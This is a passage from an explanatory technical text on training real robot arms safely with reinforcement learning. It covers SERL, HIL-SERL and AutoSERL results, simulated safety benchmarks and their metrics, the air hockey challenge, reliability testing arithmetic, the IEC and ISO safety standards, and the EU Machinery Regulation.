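Demonstrations help most when the robot gets a reward only for finishing the task. A random policy might never insert a connector, so it would have no success to learn from. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released *SERL*, a software package that starts with 20 demonstrations and then trains with RLPD, the variant of SAC that draws half of each batch from demonstrations.

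Luo, Hu and colleagues tested SERL on a Franka Panda arm with cameras. The arm learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to route a cable into a clip in 31. Moving an object between two bins took 105 minutes to learn, because the arm also learned a second policy to put the object back so that a person didn't have to. The researchers summarise these times as 25 to 50 minutes per policy on average. The arm succeeded in 100 of 100 trials on every task. SERL succeeded ten times as often as imitation alone at inserting the component and five times as often at routing the cable, even when imitation had 100 demonstrations. A group at another university then used SERL to train a peg-insertion task in 19 minutes and also succeeded in 100 of 100 trials.

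HIL-SERL adds a person who can take over during training. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the operator watched the robot and used a 3D mouse to correct it when it got stuck or was heading for a state it couldn't recover from. The software stored each correction both with the 20 to 30 initial demonstrations and in the ordinary buffer, so training drew on the corrections often. The table shows some of the tasks, each tested in 100 trials.

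| Task | Training time | Success, imitation learning | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

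For most tasks, the imitation learner received as much human help as HIL-SERL, including corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the imitation learner.

The robot needed the corrections on the harder tasks. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on the dashboard panel, though the robot still flipped an object in a pan every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three. The Jenga task used 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because a person can't usefully correct a whipping motion while it is happening.

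Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, because this makes the critic overestimate the value of the states involved. They note that they varied the starting positions only modestly and did not test the method in unstructured environments.

### Doing without the operator or outside cameras

Constant supervision takes a lot of an operator's time. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the operator's corrections with simple rules. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the gripper's position with a section of one demonstrated path. The section moves forward as the episode goes on. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point and that point lies ahead, the software steers the gripper back to within 5 mm. If the gripper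 gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it back to a chosen point and replays part of the demonstration.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test trials on each of six tasks, including plugging in a connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. Training took 8 to 45 minutes per task. AutoSERL trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, and on the spoon task it took 35 minutes compared with HIL-SERL's 70. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time, never succeeded on four of the tasks. The main comparison used fixed starting positions, but AutoSERL also did better than SERL when the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm in each direction.

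The policy improved on the demonstration in the plug task, finishing in 54 steps instead of 99. When starting positions are fixed, AutoSERL turns off its guidance once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than 10 interventions. When the researchers left the guidance on for the drawer task, performance eventually declined.

A person still has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The rules also depend on the demonstrated path staying well clear of obstacles. If the conveyor arm's demonstration passed 3 cm from the frame, the arm could drift to within 1 cm before the software intervened. Once the guidance was off, nothing in AutoSERL would stop the arm from drifting further.

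External measuring equipment, such as the motion-capture cameras that tracked SOOPER's race car, is another laboratory aid. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small NAO humanoid to dribble a ball into a goal using only its onboard sensors. The ball often left the view of the robot's camera, so the estimate of the ball's position went out of date.

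The method adds a network with a memory, which predicts where the ball has gone while it is hidden and corrects the prediction when the camera sees the ball again. Each method started with 50 demonstrations and had 7,000 actions to learn from. With the new network, the robot scored its first goal after 10 minutes and nine goals in total. It scored four with a simpler memory network and none without memory. In a later test of the new network with five ball positions, two of them new, the robot scored from every position within four minutes. These results come from one training run per method. In simulation, with five runs each, the new network learned faster than the simpler one, but their final success rates were similar.

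The NAO's software calculated rewards from its own position estimates and sometimes recorded a goal that hadn't happened, so the researchers counted real goals separately. A safety cost calculated from the robot's own estimates would have the same weakness. If the conveyor arm overestimates its clearance by 2 cm, it will record no cost while touching the frame. The NAO's reward also included a penalty that grew when the robot lost sight of the ball. A designer could add a cost whenever the robot hasn't seen a known hazard recently.

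### What kept these robots from harm

High success rates and short training times don't show that the robots trained safely. Part of the protection in SERL and HIL-SERL came from the low-level controller, which behaves like a spring between the gripper and its target position. The further away the target, the harder the arm pushes. The controller therefore limits the distance between them to a small value Δ, which limits the spring force to

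$$F_{\text{spring}} \le k_p\,\Delta ,$$

where k_p is the stiffness. A damping term adds some further force, which the same limit also bounds.

Suppose the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy picks a target 5 cm below a tabletop. Without the limit, the spring would push with 100 newtons, but with Δ set to 5 mm, it pushes with 10. The arm can still move quickly through open space because the controller applies the limit 1,000 times a second, while the policy picks a new target 10 times a second.

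This works well for pressing a part into a slot, but it doesn't remove the energy of a fast swing. If 5 kg of moving arm hits the steel frame at 1 m/s and stops within 1 mm, the average force is about 2,500 newtons. HIL-SERL used direct force commands instead of this controller for the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks. The conveyor arm would also need a speed limit or an action filter near the frame.

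| Work | Built-in protection | What people did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Policy already trained in simulation | Reset the robots and kept them safe | Reward and task success |
| SERL | Limited contact force | Gave 20 demonstrations | Success, training time, time per attempt |
| HIL-SERL | Limited contact force on most tasks | Gave demonstrations and corrections, reset some tasks | As for SERL, plus the share of steps under human control |
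| AutoSERL | Small working area, automatic return to the demonstrated path | Gave one demonstration, marked successes | Success, training time, automatic interventions |
| NAO footballer | Filter that blocked movement towards the field's edges | Gave 50 demonstrations, reset the robot and ball | Goals and time taken |

None of the five papers reports how many safety violations occurred during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues mention that a computer started up after their robot had assembled its motherboard, and they take this as a sign that training had not damaged the delicate parts. This is reasonable evidence about the motherboard but weak evidence about near misses. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a more recent method that also uses 20 demonstrations and live corrections, measures success, human intervention and efficiency.

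The rate of human intervention is a poor substitute for a violation count. An operator may take over because the robot is about to break something or because it is wasting time, and HIL-SERL's figure combines the two. The rate can also fall because the operator has become tired or more trusting. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues treat safety and autonomy as separate measures because fewer interventions may save money, but withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

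Good supervision can leave the cost critic without examples of danger, just as a filter that prevents every violation can. If the operator always takes over when the conveyor arm is 3 cm from the frame, the buffer will contain no collisions and so no costs. The operator should therefore have two buttons, one for "stuck" and one for "unsafe". The software should record a cost for each unsafe takeover and assign it to the policy's last action before the takeover.

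## Reading a simulated safety score

The robot papers in the previous section reported successes and training times but not violations. Most published violation counts come from simulated benchmarks, where a method passes if its average cost stays below a limit. To use such a score, an engineer needs to know which events add to the cost, how long an episode lasts and which dangers the simulator leaves out.

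### What Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium count

In 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses for three robots. Point slides around a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The layout changes at random every episode, so the policy can't memorise it.

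The robot incurs a cost if it enters a marked danger area, touches a fragile vase or a rigid pillar, presses the wrong button, or makes contact with a moving object called a gremlin. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the cost of a step is 1 if any of these events occur and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy passes if its average total cost per episode is at most 25. Ray and colleagues left other users free to set a different limit, but many later papers kept 25.

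Agents could easily keep their safety cost low by giving up the task. Over the 18 courses with obstacles, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier kept its cost close to the limit but earned only 24% as much reward as plain PPO, which ignores cost. With the Doggo robot, it earned no reward.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, speed-limited running tasks, camera images and teams of robots to the suite. It kept the cost limit of 25 and tested eight constrained on-policy methods. The average cost exceeded the limit in 87 of the 160 combinations of method and task on the 20 navigation tasks, but in only 4 of 48 on the six speed-limit tasks.

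The same method can also pass or fail depending on who wrote the code. Ji and colleagues tested their own version and another group's version of TRPO-Lag, an on-policy method that uses a Lagrange multiplier, on a humanoid with a speed limit. The two earned almost the same reward, but one had an average cost of about 60 and the other about 20.

### From an episode budget to an hourly rate

A site's safety rules are more likely to refer to hours or shifts than to episodes. If an episode has T steps of Δt seconds each, a budget of d cost steps per episode allows

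$$\frac{3600\,d}{T\,\Delta t}\ \text{cost steps per hour.}$$

COX-Q's navigation policies eventually met a cost limit of 10 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, it lasts 20 seconds, so the limit still allows 1,800 cost steps an hour. The more common limit of 25 allows 4,500.

The result depends on the step length, which an engineer has to look up for each robot. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, lists step lengths from 0.008 seconds for a simple sliding robot to 0.05 seconds for a four-legged one. The table applies these lengths to a 1,000-step episode.

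| Step length | Episode length | Hourly cost steps at a limit of 10 | Hourly cost steps at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 s | 8 s | 4,500 | 11,250 |
| 0.02 s | 20 s | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| 0.05 s | 50 s | 720 | 1,800 |

The share of time is the same in every row. A limit of 10 lets the robot spend 1% of its time in violation, or 36 seconds an hour, and a limit of 25 allows 90 seconds.

The conveyor arm's limit of six unsafe steps a minute comes to 360 an hour. Its site allows one hard contact per eight-hour shift, or 0.125 an hour, and safety standards for protective functions allow far fewer dangerous failures than that. These rates aren't directly comparable, because an unsafe step is usually not an accident. But a policy can pass the benchmark without any evidence that it would meet the site's rule.

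A count of cost steps also differs from a count of events. At 0.02 seconds a step, 1,800 cost steps could be 1,800 separate brief contacts with an obstacle, 18 two-second visits to a danger area, or a single 36-second stay.

### How long a violation lasts

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates these cases, called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, the software finds the longest unbroken run of cost steps and divides it by the length of the episode. It then takes the highest value in each *rollout*, the batch of episodes collected between updates:

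$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\text{episodes in the rollout}} \frac{\text{longest run of cost steps}}{\text{episode length}} .$$

EMCC is the average of the episode scores over a period of training. If the conveyor arm leans on its frame for 600 consecutive steps of a 1,200-step episode, that episode scores 0.5. An episode of the same length with six separate one-step violations scores less than 0.001.

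Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC for each third of training, using only the worst 10% of rollouts. The table lists the three values in order for Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SAC-LB is a version of SAC that replaces the multiplier with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit.

| Method | Circling inside a boundary | Reaching goals | Hopping under a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag (on-policy) | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 |
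| CPO (on-policy) | 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 |
| SAC-Lag (off-policy) | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 |
| SAC-LB (off-policy) | 0.70, 0.27, 0.48 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 |
| WCSAC (off-policy) | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.34 | 0.69, 0.42, 0.54 |

Eckel and colleagues conclude that long violations become less common during on-policy training, while off-policy methods show no clear trend and sometimes get worse towards the end. The hopping robot results fit this best. By the last third of training, the worst rollouts of SAC-Lag, an off-policy method, broke the speed limit continuously for 97% of the episode. The other two tasks fit less clearly, because SAC-Lag improved as much as any on-policy method on the circling task, and TRPO-Lag, which is on-policy, got slightly worse on the goal-reaching task. Each figure averages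 only three training runs.

The measure also makes off-policy methods look better than they are. The formula takes the worst episode in each rollout, and in these experiments an on-policy rollout had 10 or 20 episodes while an off-policy rollout had one. If one episode in 20 contains a long violation, 5% of one-episode rollouts will include such an episode, compared with 40% of ten-episode rollouts. This distorts comparisons between on-policy and off-policy methods, but it doesn't affect trends within one method.

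One comparison is still valid despite this. On a small test course that Eckel and colleagues designed, CPO and WCSAC both violated the constraints in 11% of their training steps. In the last third, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, even though the formula favours WCSAC. In a 50-step episode, these values correspond to 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps.

A low EMCC can also be misleading. On the same kind of course, TRPO-Lag scored about 0.2 late in training because it had learned to cross the forbidden area by the shortest route. Its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. EMCC also doesn't measure force, so a full-speed collision that lasts one step gets the lowest possible score above zero.

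### What the simulators leave out

Ray and colleagues say their courses are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but don't simulate them exactly. For example, the simulated robot carries on undamaged after hitting a pillar, while a conveyor arm with a bent gripper would work badly until someone repaired it. The standard costs also leave out motor heat and gear wear, so a policy that jerks the robot's joints back and forth can still pass.

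The simulated robot also has unusually good sensors. By default, Safety Gym calculates distance readings from the known positions of objects and gives a separate set of readings for each kind of object, so the policy does not have to distinguish goals from hazards. A real camera might lose sight of a part when the arm moves in front of it.

The simulator waits while the policy calculates its next action. On a real site, the belt keeps moving.

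Gremlins are the closest stand-ins for people in these courses, but they don't reach for a jammed part or step back when the robot approaches. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite doesn't fully cover constraints that protect people working with robots, and they warn that its results may not carry over to complex safety-critical uses.

Resets take almost no time in simulation. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If a person needed one minute to put a real robot and its surroundings back in place after each episode, the resets would take 167 hours, compared with 56 hours of robot motion at 0.02 seconds a step.

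### Newer suites for vision and speed

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) replaces the perfect distance readings with images. In its six tasks, built on the engine of the video game Doom, the policy sees a 160-by-120-pixel picture covering 90 degrees, so a hazard can be out of view. The cost also often reflects severity. In one task, the character has to get to the bottom of a cave, and a longer fall incurs a higher cost. In another, carrying too much weight incurs a cost and slows the character down, which makes the rest of the task harder.

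Six baseline methods had trouble balancing performance against the safety limit in the HASARD suite. An episode lasts 2,100 steps, or 60 seconds, so multiplying the suite's per-episode limits by 60 gives hourly rates. By its own account, HASARD lacks accurate physics and realistic images, so it is more useful for studying how a policy performs with a limited view than for predicting how a robot will behave.

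CRAX makes it practical to repeat experiments by running thousands of simulated robots on one graphics processor. On three shared tasks, its top speed was 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues used CRAX to test seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times at every level of each task, for 500 million steps per run.

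With a cost limit of 25, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the limit on 96% of the 24 task versions. But among the methods that met the limit, it earned the highest reward on only two versions. P3O, which applies a growing penalty when the cost exceeds the limit, earned the highest reward on eight but met the limit on only 71%. When the policies had to learn from camera images, even plain PPO failed to learn anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

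On two of the easiest versions, plain PPO finished within the cost limit even though it ignores cost, so passing those tasks doesn't show how well a method handles constraints. Final costs were also misleading on a humanoid with a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods throughout training. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training.

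The repeated runs also show how uncertain many published scores are. With two training runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% above and below the average score. With three runs it extended 40%, and with five, 22%. Ray and colleagues used three runs, as did Eckel and colleagues. Even a narrow interval from three runs may be luck. On two CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree.

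Rankings can also depend on tuning. On a box-pushing task, changing one ordinary PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of the previous best method.

In CRAX's small test of off-policy learning, SAC-Lag met the limit on all four tasks. It earned more reward than PPO with a multiplier on two tasks and less on the other two, where it stayed far below the limit. But every method trained for 500 million steps, which for the humanoid would be 87 days of continuous movement. The test shows that SAC-Lag can match an on-policy method when data is plentiful, but not whether it can do so with the amount of data a real robot could collect.

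### Counting damage

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a damage model to two existing simulators of household robots. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. Heat, liquids and contact forces reduce it, and nothing restores it during the episode. The mechanical damage at each step is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E\big).$$

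F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the object accelerates, as when something knocks it over. F⊥ is the rest of the contact force, as when a gripper squeezes the object. The settings α and β weight these two forces, E is the load the object can withstand, and Λ sets how quickly the object breaks when the load exceeds E.

Suppose the conveyor arm's gripper can withstand 50 newtons, both weights are 1, and Λ is 0.1 per newton. A push of 40 newtons does no damage, however long it lasts. A blow of 250 newtons removes 20 points of health per time step, so five such steps would destroy the gripper. An off-policy learner could store this damage figure in its replay buffer as the cost.

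Balaji and colleagues used the model to test GR00T, a large pretrained model from Nvidia that controls robots from camera images and instructions. GR00T completed many of the tasks but usually damaged something in the process.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a cupboard door | 92% | 32% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |
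| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

Training with a penalty for damage raised the share of safe completions from almost zero to over 80% when a robot learned to place a plate from scratch. These experiments used PPO with a fixed penalty, so they don't test off-policy or constrained methods.

Balaji and colleagues also ran two policies on a real Franka Panda arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour water near a laptop. Both had learned in the simulator by imitating demonstrations. The first used demonstrations from operators who had no information about damage, and the second used a set from which the software had removed every damaging episode. Over 20 trials each, they completed about the same number of tasks, but the first behaved unsafely in 75% of trials and the second in 15%.

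This is direct evidence that a simulated damage measure can make a real robot gentler. The sample is small, and the researchers had to judge damage by eye because real objects have no health reading. An engineer also has to set the thresholds for every object by hand. If the engineer overestimates what the gripper can withstand, a policy that breaks the gripper could still get a perfect score.

### A "deployable" label and a real robot

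The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, tested how well a simulated safety score carries over to a real machine. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, which was to control a seven-joint Kuka arm holding a mallet by sending it 50 commands a second. Teams developed their policies in an ideal simulator. The organisers then scored them in a modified one, where the model of the arm was slightly wrong, the measurements were noisy, air disturbed the puck and the tracking system sometimes lost it. Each team could try its policy there once a day and download the data, much as if it had limited time on a real robot.

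The organisers gave penalty points for each episode in which the policy broke a limit:

| Limit | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Mallet stays over the table and within 2 cm of the set height | 3 |
| Joint angles stay within range | 2 |
| Joint speeds stay within range | 1 |
| Each command takes less than 0.02 seconds to calculate | 0.5 to 2 |

In the qualifying round, each policy played 1,000 episodes of each of three skills: hitting the puck at the goal, defending, and moving the puck into a good position. Each episode lasted up to 10 seconds, for a maximum of about 2.8 hours per skill. A policy with at most 500 points was classed as "deployable", one with more than 500 and up to 1,500 as "improvable", and one with more than 1,500 as "non-deployable".

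A policy labelled deployable could therefore move the mallet out of bounds in 166 of its 1,000 episodes, or about once a minute, or it could instead break a joint speed limit in half of them. The label meant that a policy had done well enough in simulation to rank above the others, but an engineer would need to know much more before switching on the conveyor arm.

The table shows some of the results, with the penalty points for each entry's worst skill.

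| Entry | Penalty points | Label | Hitting success | Defending success | Positioning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey (winner) | 327.5 | Deployable | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Air-HocKIT | 341 | Deployable | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% |
| ATACOM baseline | 33 | Deployable | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% |
| Kalash Jain | 0 | Deployable | 0% | 19.5% | 8.3% |
| RL3_polimi | 920 | Improvable | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% |

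The organisers' baseline used ATACOM, the method that slows a robot as it approaches a limit. It had a tenth of the winner's penalty points but was much less successful at all three skills. The only entry with no penalty points never scored a goal. RL3_polimi got its 920 penalty points for hitting and only 1.5 for defending, so its label is very inaccurate for defending.

The winner relied mainly on conventional planning and used learning to support it. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with penalties could stay within the limits in familiar conditions but fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Teams that used more conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of the arm's geometry, kept to the limits better.

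In the tournament that followed, games lasted 15 minutes, and an agent could have at most 45 penalty points per game to be labelled deployable. AiRLIHockey won the tournament and all 11 of its games, but it had between 54 and 78 penalty points in each, so it never met the deployable standard. A high violation count can come from a software bug as well as from poor learning. Air-HocKIT had between 93.5 and 358 points per game in the first round because of a bug, and between 3 and 17 after the team fixed it.

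The organisers also added the simulator's faults one at a time. Lost tracking and disturbances to the puck reduced success the most. The inaccurate arm model had little effect because the arm's low-level controller corrected the errors, and most teams filtered out the measurement noise. For the conveyor arm, this suggests an engineer should test what happens when the camera loses a part before spending weeks on a more exact model of the joints. However, the test measured success at the task, so it doesn't show which faults caused the violations.

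Then the organisers put the top three teams' policies on real arms. Reading the sensors, calculating the action and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, a delay that was not included in training. At 50 commands a second, each action was two steps late. With the same delay, the conveyor arm would travel another 4 cm at 1 m/s before responding.

Every team did considerably worse on the real robot than in simulation. The organisers had to retune the policies by hand and add a safety layer that checked each action before the arm carried it out. They also mounted the mallet on a gas spring with a foam core to soften contact with the table. With these changes, the arms played full games with only minor problems, such as a flipped mallet.

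Liu and colleagues conclude that their modified simulator closely predicts behaviour on the real robot. The approach that won in simulation also performed best on the real table, which supports using the simulator to rank policies. The evidence that it predicts violations is much weaker. It comes from two recorded games among three teams, in which a safety layer blocked many of the violations a policy might have caused, and the organisers do not report penalty points for those games.

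An engineer could run a similar test for the conveyor arm by adding a 40-millisecond delay and brief camera failures to the simulator. If violations rise sharply, the policy isn't ready for the real machine. If they stay low, the next step is a slow trial beside the foam frame, with the safety layer recording every action it blocks.

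## Gathering the evidence for a hazardous site

Suppose the conveyor arm passes its slow trial beside the foam frame, and the safety layer rarely has to block a command. The people who run the site still have to decide whether to let the arm work at full speed beside the steel frame, and perhaps beside a person.

The assessment starts with a list of hazards, which depends on the site. In a nuclear cell, radiation may keep people out for months, so an arm that stops while holding a container is a serious problem. In a mine, dust can blind a camera. In a chemical plant, a wrong valve setting may cause damage twenty minutes later. On a shared factory floor, someone will eventually reach into the robot's workspace to free a jammed part.

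For each hazard, the engineer defines a *safety function*, a specific action that prevents the harm, and sets a maximum rate at which that function may fail. For the conveyor arm, the list might begin like this:

| Hazard | Safety function | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone freeing a jammed part | Cut motor power when anyone enters the cell | Light curtain and safety relay |
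| The arm hits the frame at speed | Limit speed near the frame | Monitor in the motor drives |
| The gripper drops a part when the power fails | Hold the part without power | Spring |
| The stopped arm traps someone | Let a person push the arm away | Brake-release button |

The protections in the last column, like the emergency stop, have to work without the learned policy, so the policy isn't listed there. An action filter can be an extra layer of protection, but it isn't independent of the policy if both rely on the same camera.

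The site also needs to control later changes. A heavier gripper lengthens the arm's stopping distance, so a test with the old gripper no longer applies. The engineer records the policy, filter settings, gripper and belt speed that the team tested, and what the team must retest if any of them changes. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061, an international standard for machine control systems, added a functional safety plan and updated the rules on configuration management.

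### Violations and dangerous failures

A benchmark's step cost records that the robot was somewhere it shouldn't have been, whereas a *dangerous failure* leaves a safety function unable to act when someone needs it. If the contacts of the arm's safety relay weld together, for example, the light curtain can no longer cut the power. The arm may then run for months without incurring any step cost, because nobody steps into the cell. Conversely, an arm may spend 90 seconds of every hour too close to the frame, as a typical benchmark budget allows, while every safety function works.

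The two quantities meet in a simple estimate of how often the arm will do harm:

$$\text{harm per hour} \approx D \times P ,$$

where D is how often per hour the arm creates a situation that needs the safety function, and P is the chance that the function fails when needed. Safe reinforcement learning can lower D. It does nothing for P, which depends on relays, sensors and brakes. A simulated score such as the air hockey "deployable" label is at best weak evidence about D.

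### How long testing alone would take

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The site allows at most one hard contact per eight-hour shift, or 0.125 an hour. To show that it meets this limit, the arm needs to run for 24 hours, or three shifts, without a hard contact. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, it needs to run for 3 million hours without one, which is 342 years of continuous running.

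A machine whose true failure rate is exactly one per million hours has only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. If its rate is ten times lower, the chance is 74%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to last 542 years.

The calculation also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Hours on last month's policy count as evidence for this month's only if the engineer has some other reason to believe that the two policies fail equally often.

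### What shortens the test

An independent protective layer saves the most testing time, because the engineer can then test D and P separately. Suppose the arm needs its protective stop less than once in 10,000 hours, and the stop fails less than once in 100 uses. The stop would then fail when needed less than once in a million hours. Showing that the arm needs the stop this rarely takes 30,000 hours without the arm needing it. Showing that the stop is this reliable takes about 300 test stops without a failure, which a technician could finish in a few days. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. The technician has to repeat some of the test stops later because relays and brakes wear.

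Multiplying the two numbers is right only if the layers fail independently. If one dangerous situation in 20 comes from a power fault that also disables the stop, the rate of harm rises to about six per million hours, however good the policy is. Looking for such shared causes is tedious, but it may matter more than another month of training.

Using many machines shortens the calendar time. Thirty arms can collect 30,000 hours in 42 days. They must run the same policy on similar work, and if they handle only clean, well-placed parts, their hours provide little evidence about greasy ones.

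Engineers can also stage rare events. Suppose a part jams against the frame once in 10,000 hours, and the main worry is how the arm reacts. A technician could create 3,000 jams in 50 hours, at one a minute, while waiting for that many to happen naturally would take 30 million hours. If the arm handles all of them safely, the chance of a dangerous reaction to a jam is below one in 1,000, so this hazard contributes less than one failure per 10 million hours. This method only works if someone thinks of the event first, knows roughly how often it happens, and stages it realistically.

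For a small enough component, proof can replace much of the testing. A speed monitor for the arm might apply one rule:

$$v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le x ,$$

where v is the speed towards the frame, x the distance to it, τ the reaction time and b the braking rate. With τ = 0.05 seconds and b = 5 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s must be at least 15 cm away. Software can check the monitor's code for every combination of speed and distance, which no number of test runs could do. The engineer still has to measure the brakes, the delay and the error in x. A policy network with hundreds of thousands of weights is a much less promising subject for such a proof, and what would one even prove about how it handles a greasy part?

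### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, uses performance levels from a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both scales set limits on dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule to those limits.

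| Dangerous failures per hour, below | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | Level b | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | Level d | 3 million | 342 |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | Level e | 30 million | 3,425 |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | None | 300 million | about 34,000 |

Level c falls between b and d. For functions needed less than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the chance of failure per use. A stop that fails less than once in 100 uses is within the SIL 2 range.

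Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from component data instead of testing a relay for 342 years. They also duplicate parts and add automatic checks that find faults early. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design errors, and IEC 61508 addresses these by requiring stricter development methods at each higher level. Those methods suit code that a programmer writes from a specification. A trained policy has no specification for each of its weights, which makes it hard to use as a safety function at any level.

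ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1 deals with the robot itself and part 2 with the application around it, including the gripper, the parts and the people nearby. A certified robot arm can therefore still be part of an unsafe cell. If the conveyor arm starts carrying sharp-edged sheet metal, for example, its old assessment of contact with people no longer holds. The 2025 edition makes the functional safety requirements more explicit and adds guidance on human contact that used to be in a separate document.

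The latest published edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Genorma's standards listing *IEC 61508-1 ED3* still shows the first part of the third edition as in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

The new edition divides artificial intelligence into "software technology classes". Roughly, class I is technology that existing safety methods can handle, and class II is technology for which engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gaps. In the draft published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I algorithms as it stands, and to class II algorithms together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause that sets out this rule doesn't include a third class, for which nobody has identified adequate methods.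 An engineer who wants a neural network to perform a safety function will first have to argue which class it belongs to.

### Learned safety components under EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027 under the timetable adopted in 2023. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need third-party assessment. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

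Whether these two categories apply depends on what the learned part does. If the conveyor arm's policy only moves parts, and a light curtain and relay protect people, the policy doesn't ensure a safety function and the categories don't seem to apply. If the designer relies on a learned safety critic to decide when to stop the arm for a person, they probably do. This is a practical reason to keep learning out of the safety functions, separate from the statistical one. The manufacturer must still assess the risks that the policy creates.

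It is less clear whether a network that has stopped learning is still "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it is, because the complexity that worries regulators comes from training and remains after training ends. On that reading, most machine-learning components in safety functions would need the stricter assessment, and freezing the policy would not avoid it. Intertek sells services of this kind, and its interpretation doesn't bind courts or regulators. A manufacturer planning around the opposite reading should still get an answer from its assessor before building the machine.

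The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulation now defines "substantial modification" of machinery after sale and will require whoever modifies it to assess the risk. The definition includes digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee, if they create a new hazard or increase a risk and so require new protective measures. An update to the arm's learned policy could qualify, so a manufacturer that expects to retrain the arm should plan for this in the original assessment.

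Nuclear sites are a partial exception. The legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, excludes machinery specially designed for or used in a nuclear installation, but only where complying with the regulation might undermine the installation's nuclear safety. Using an ordinary robot arm in a nuclear building therefore doesn't by itself exempt it.

### Frozen, updated in batches, or learning in service

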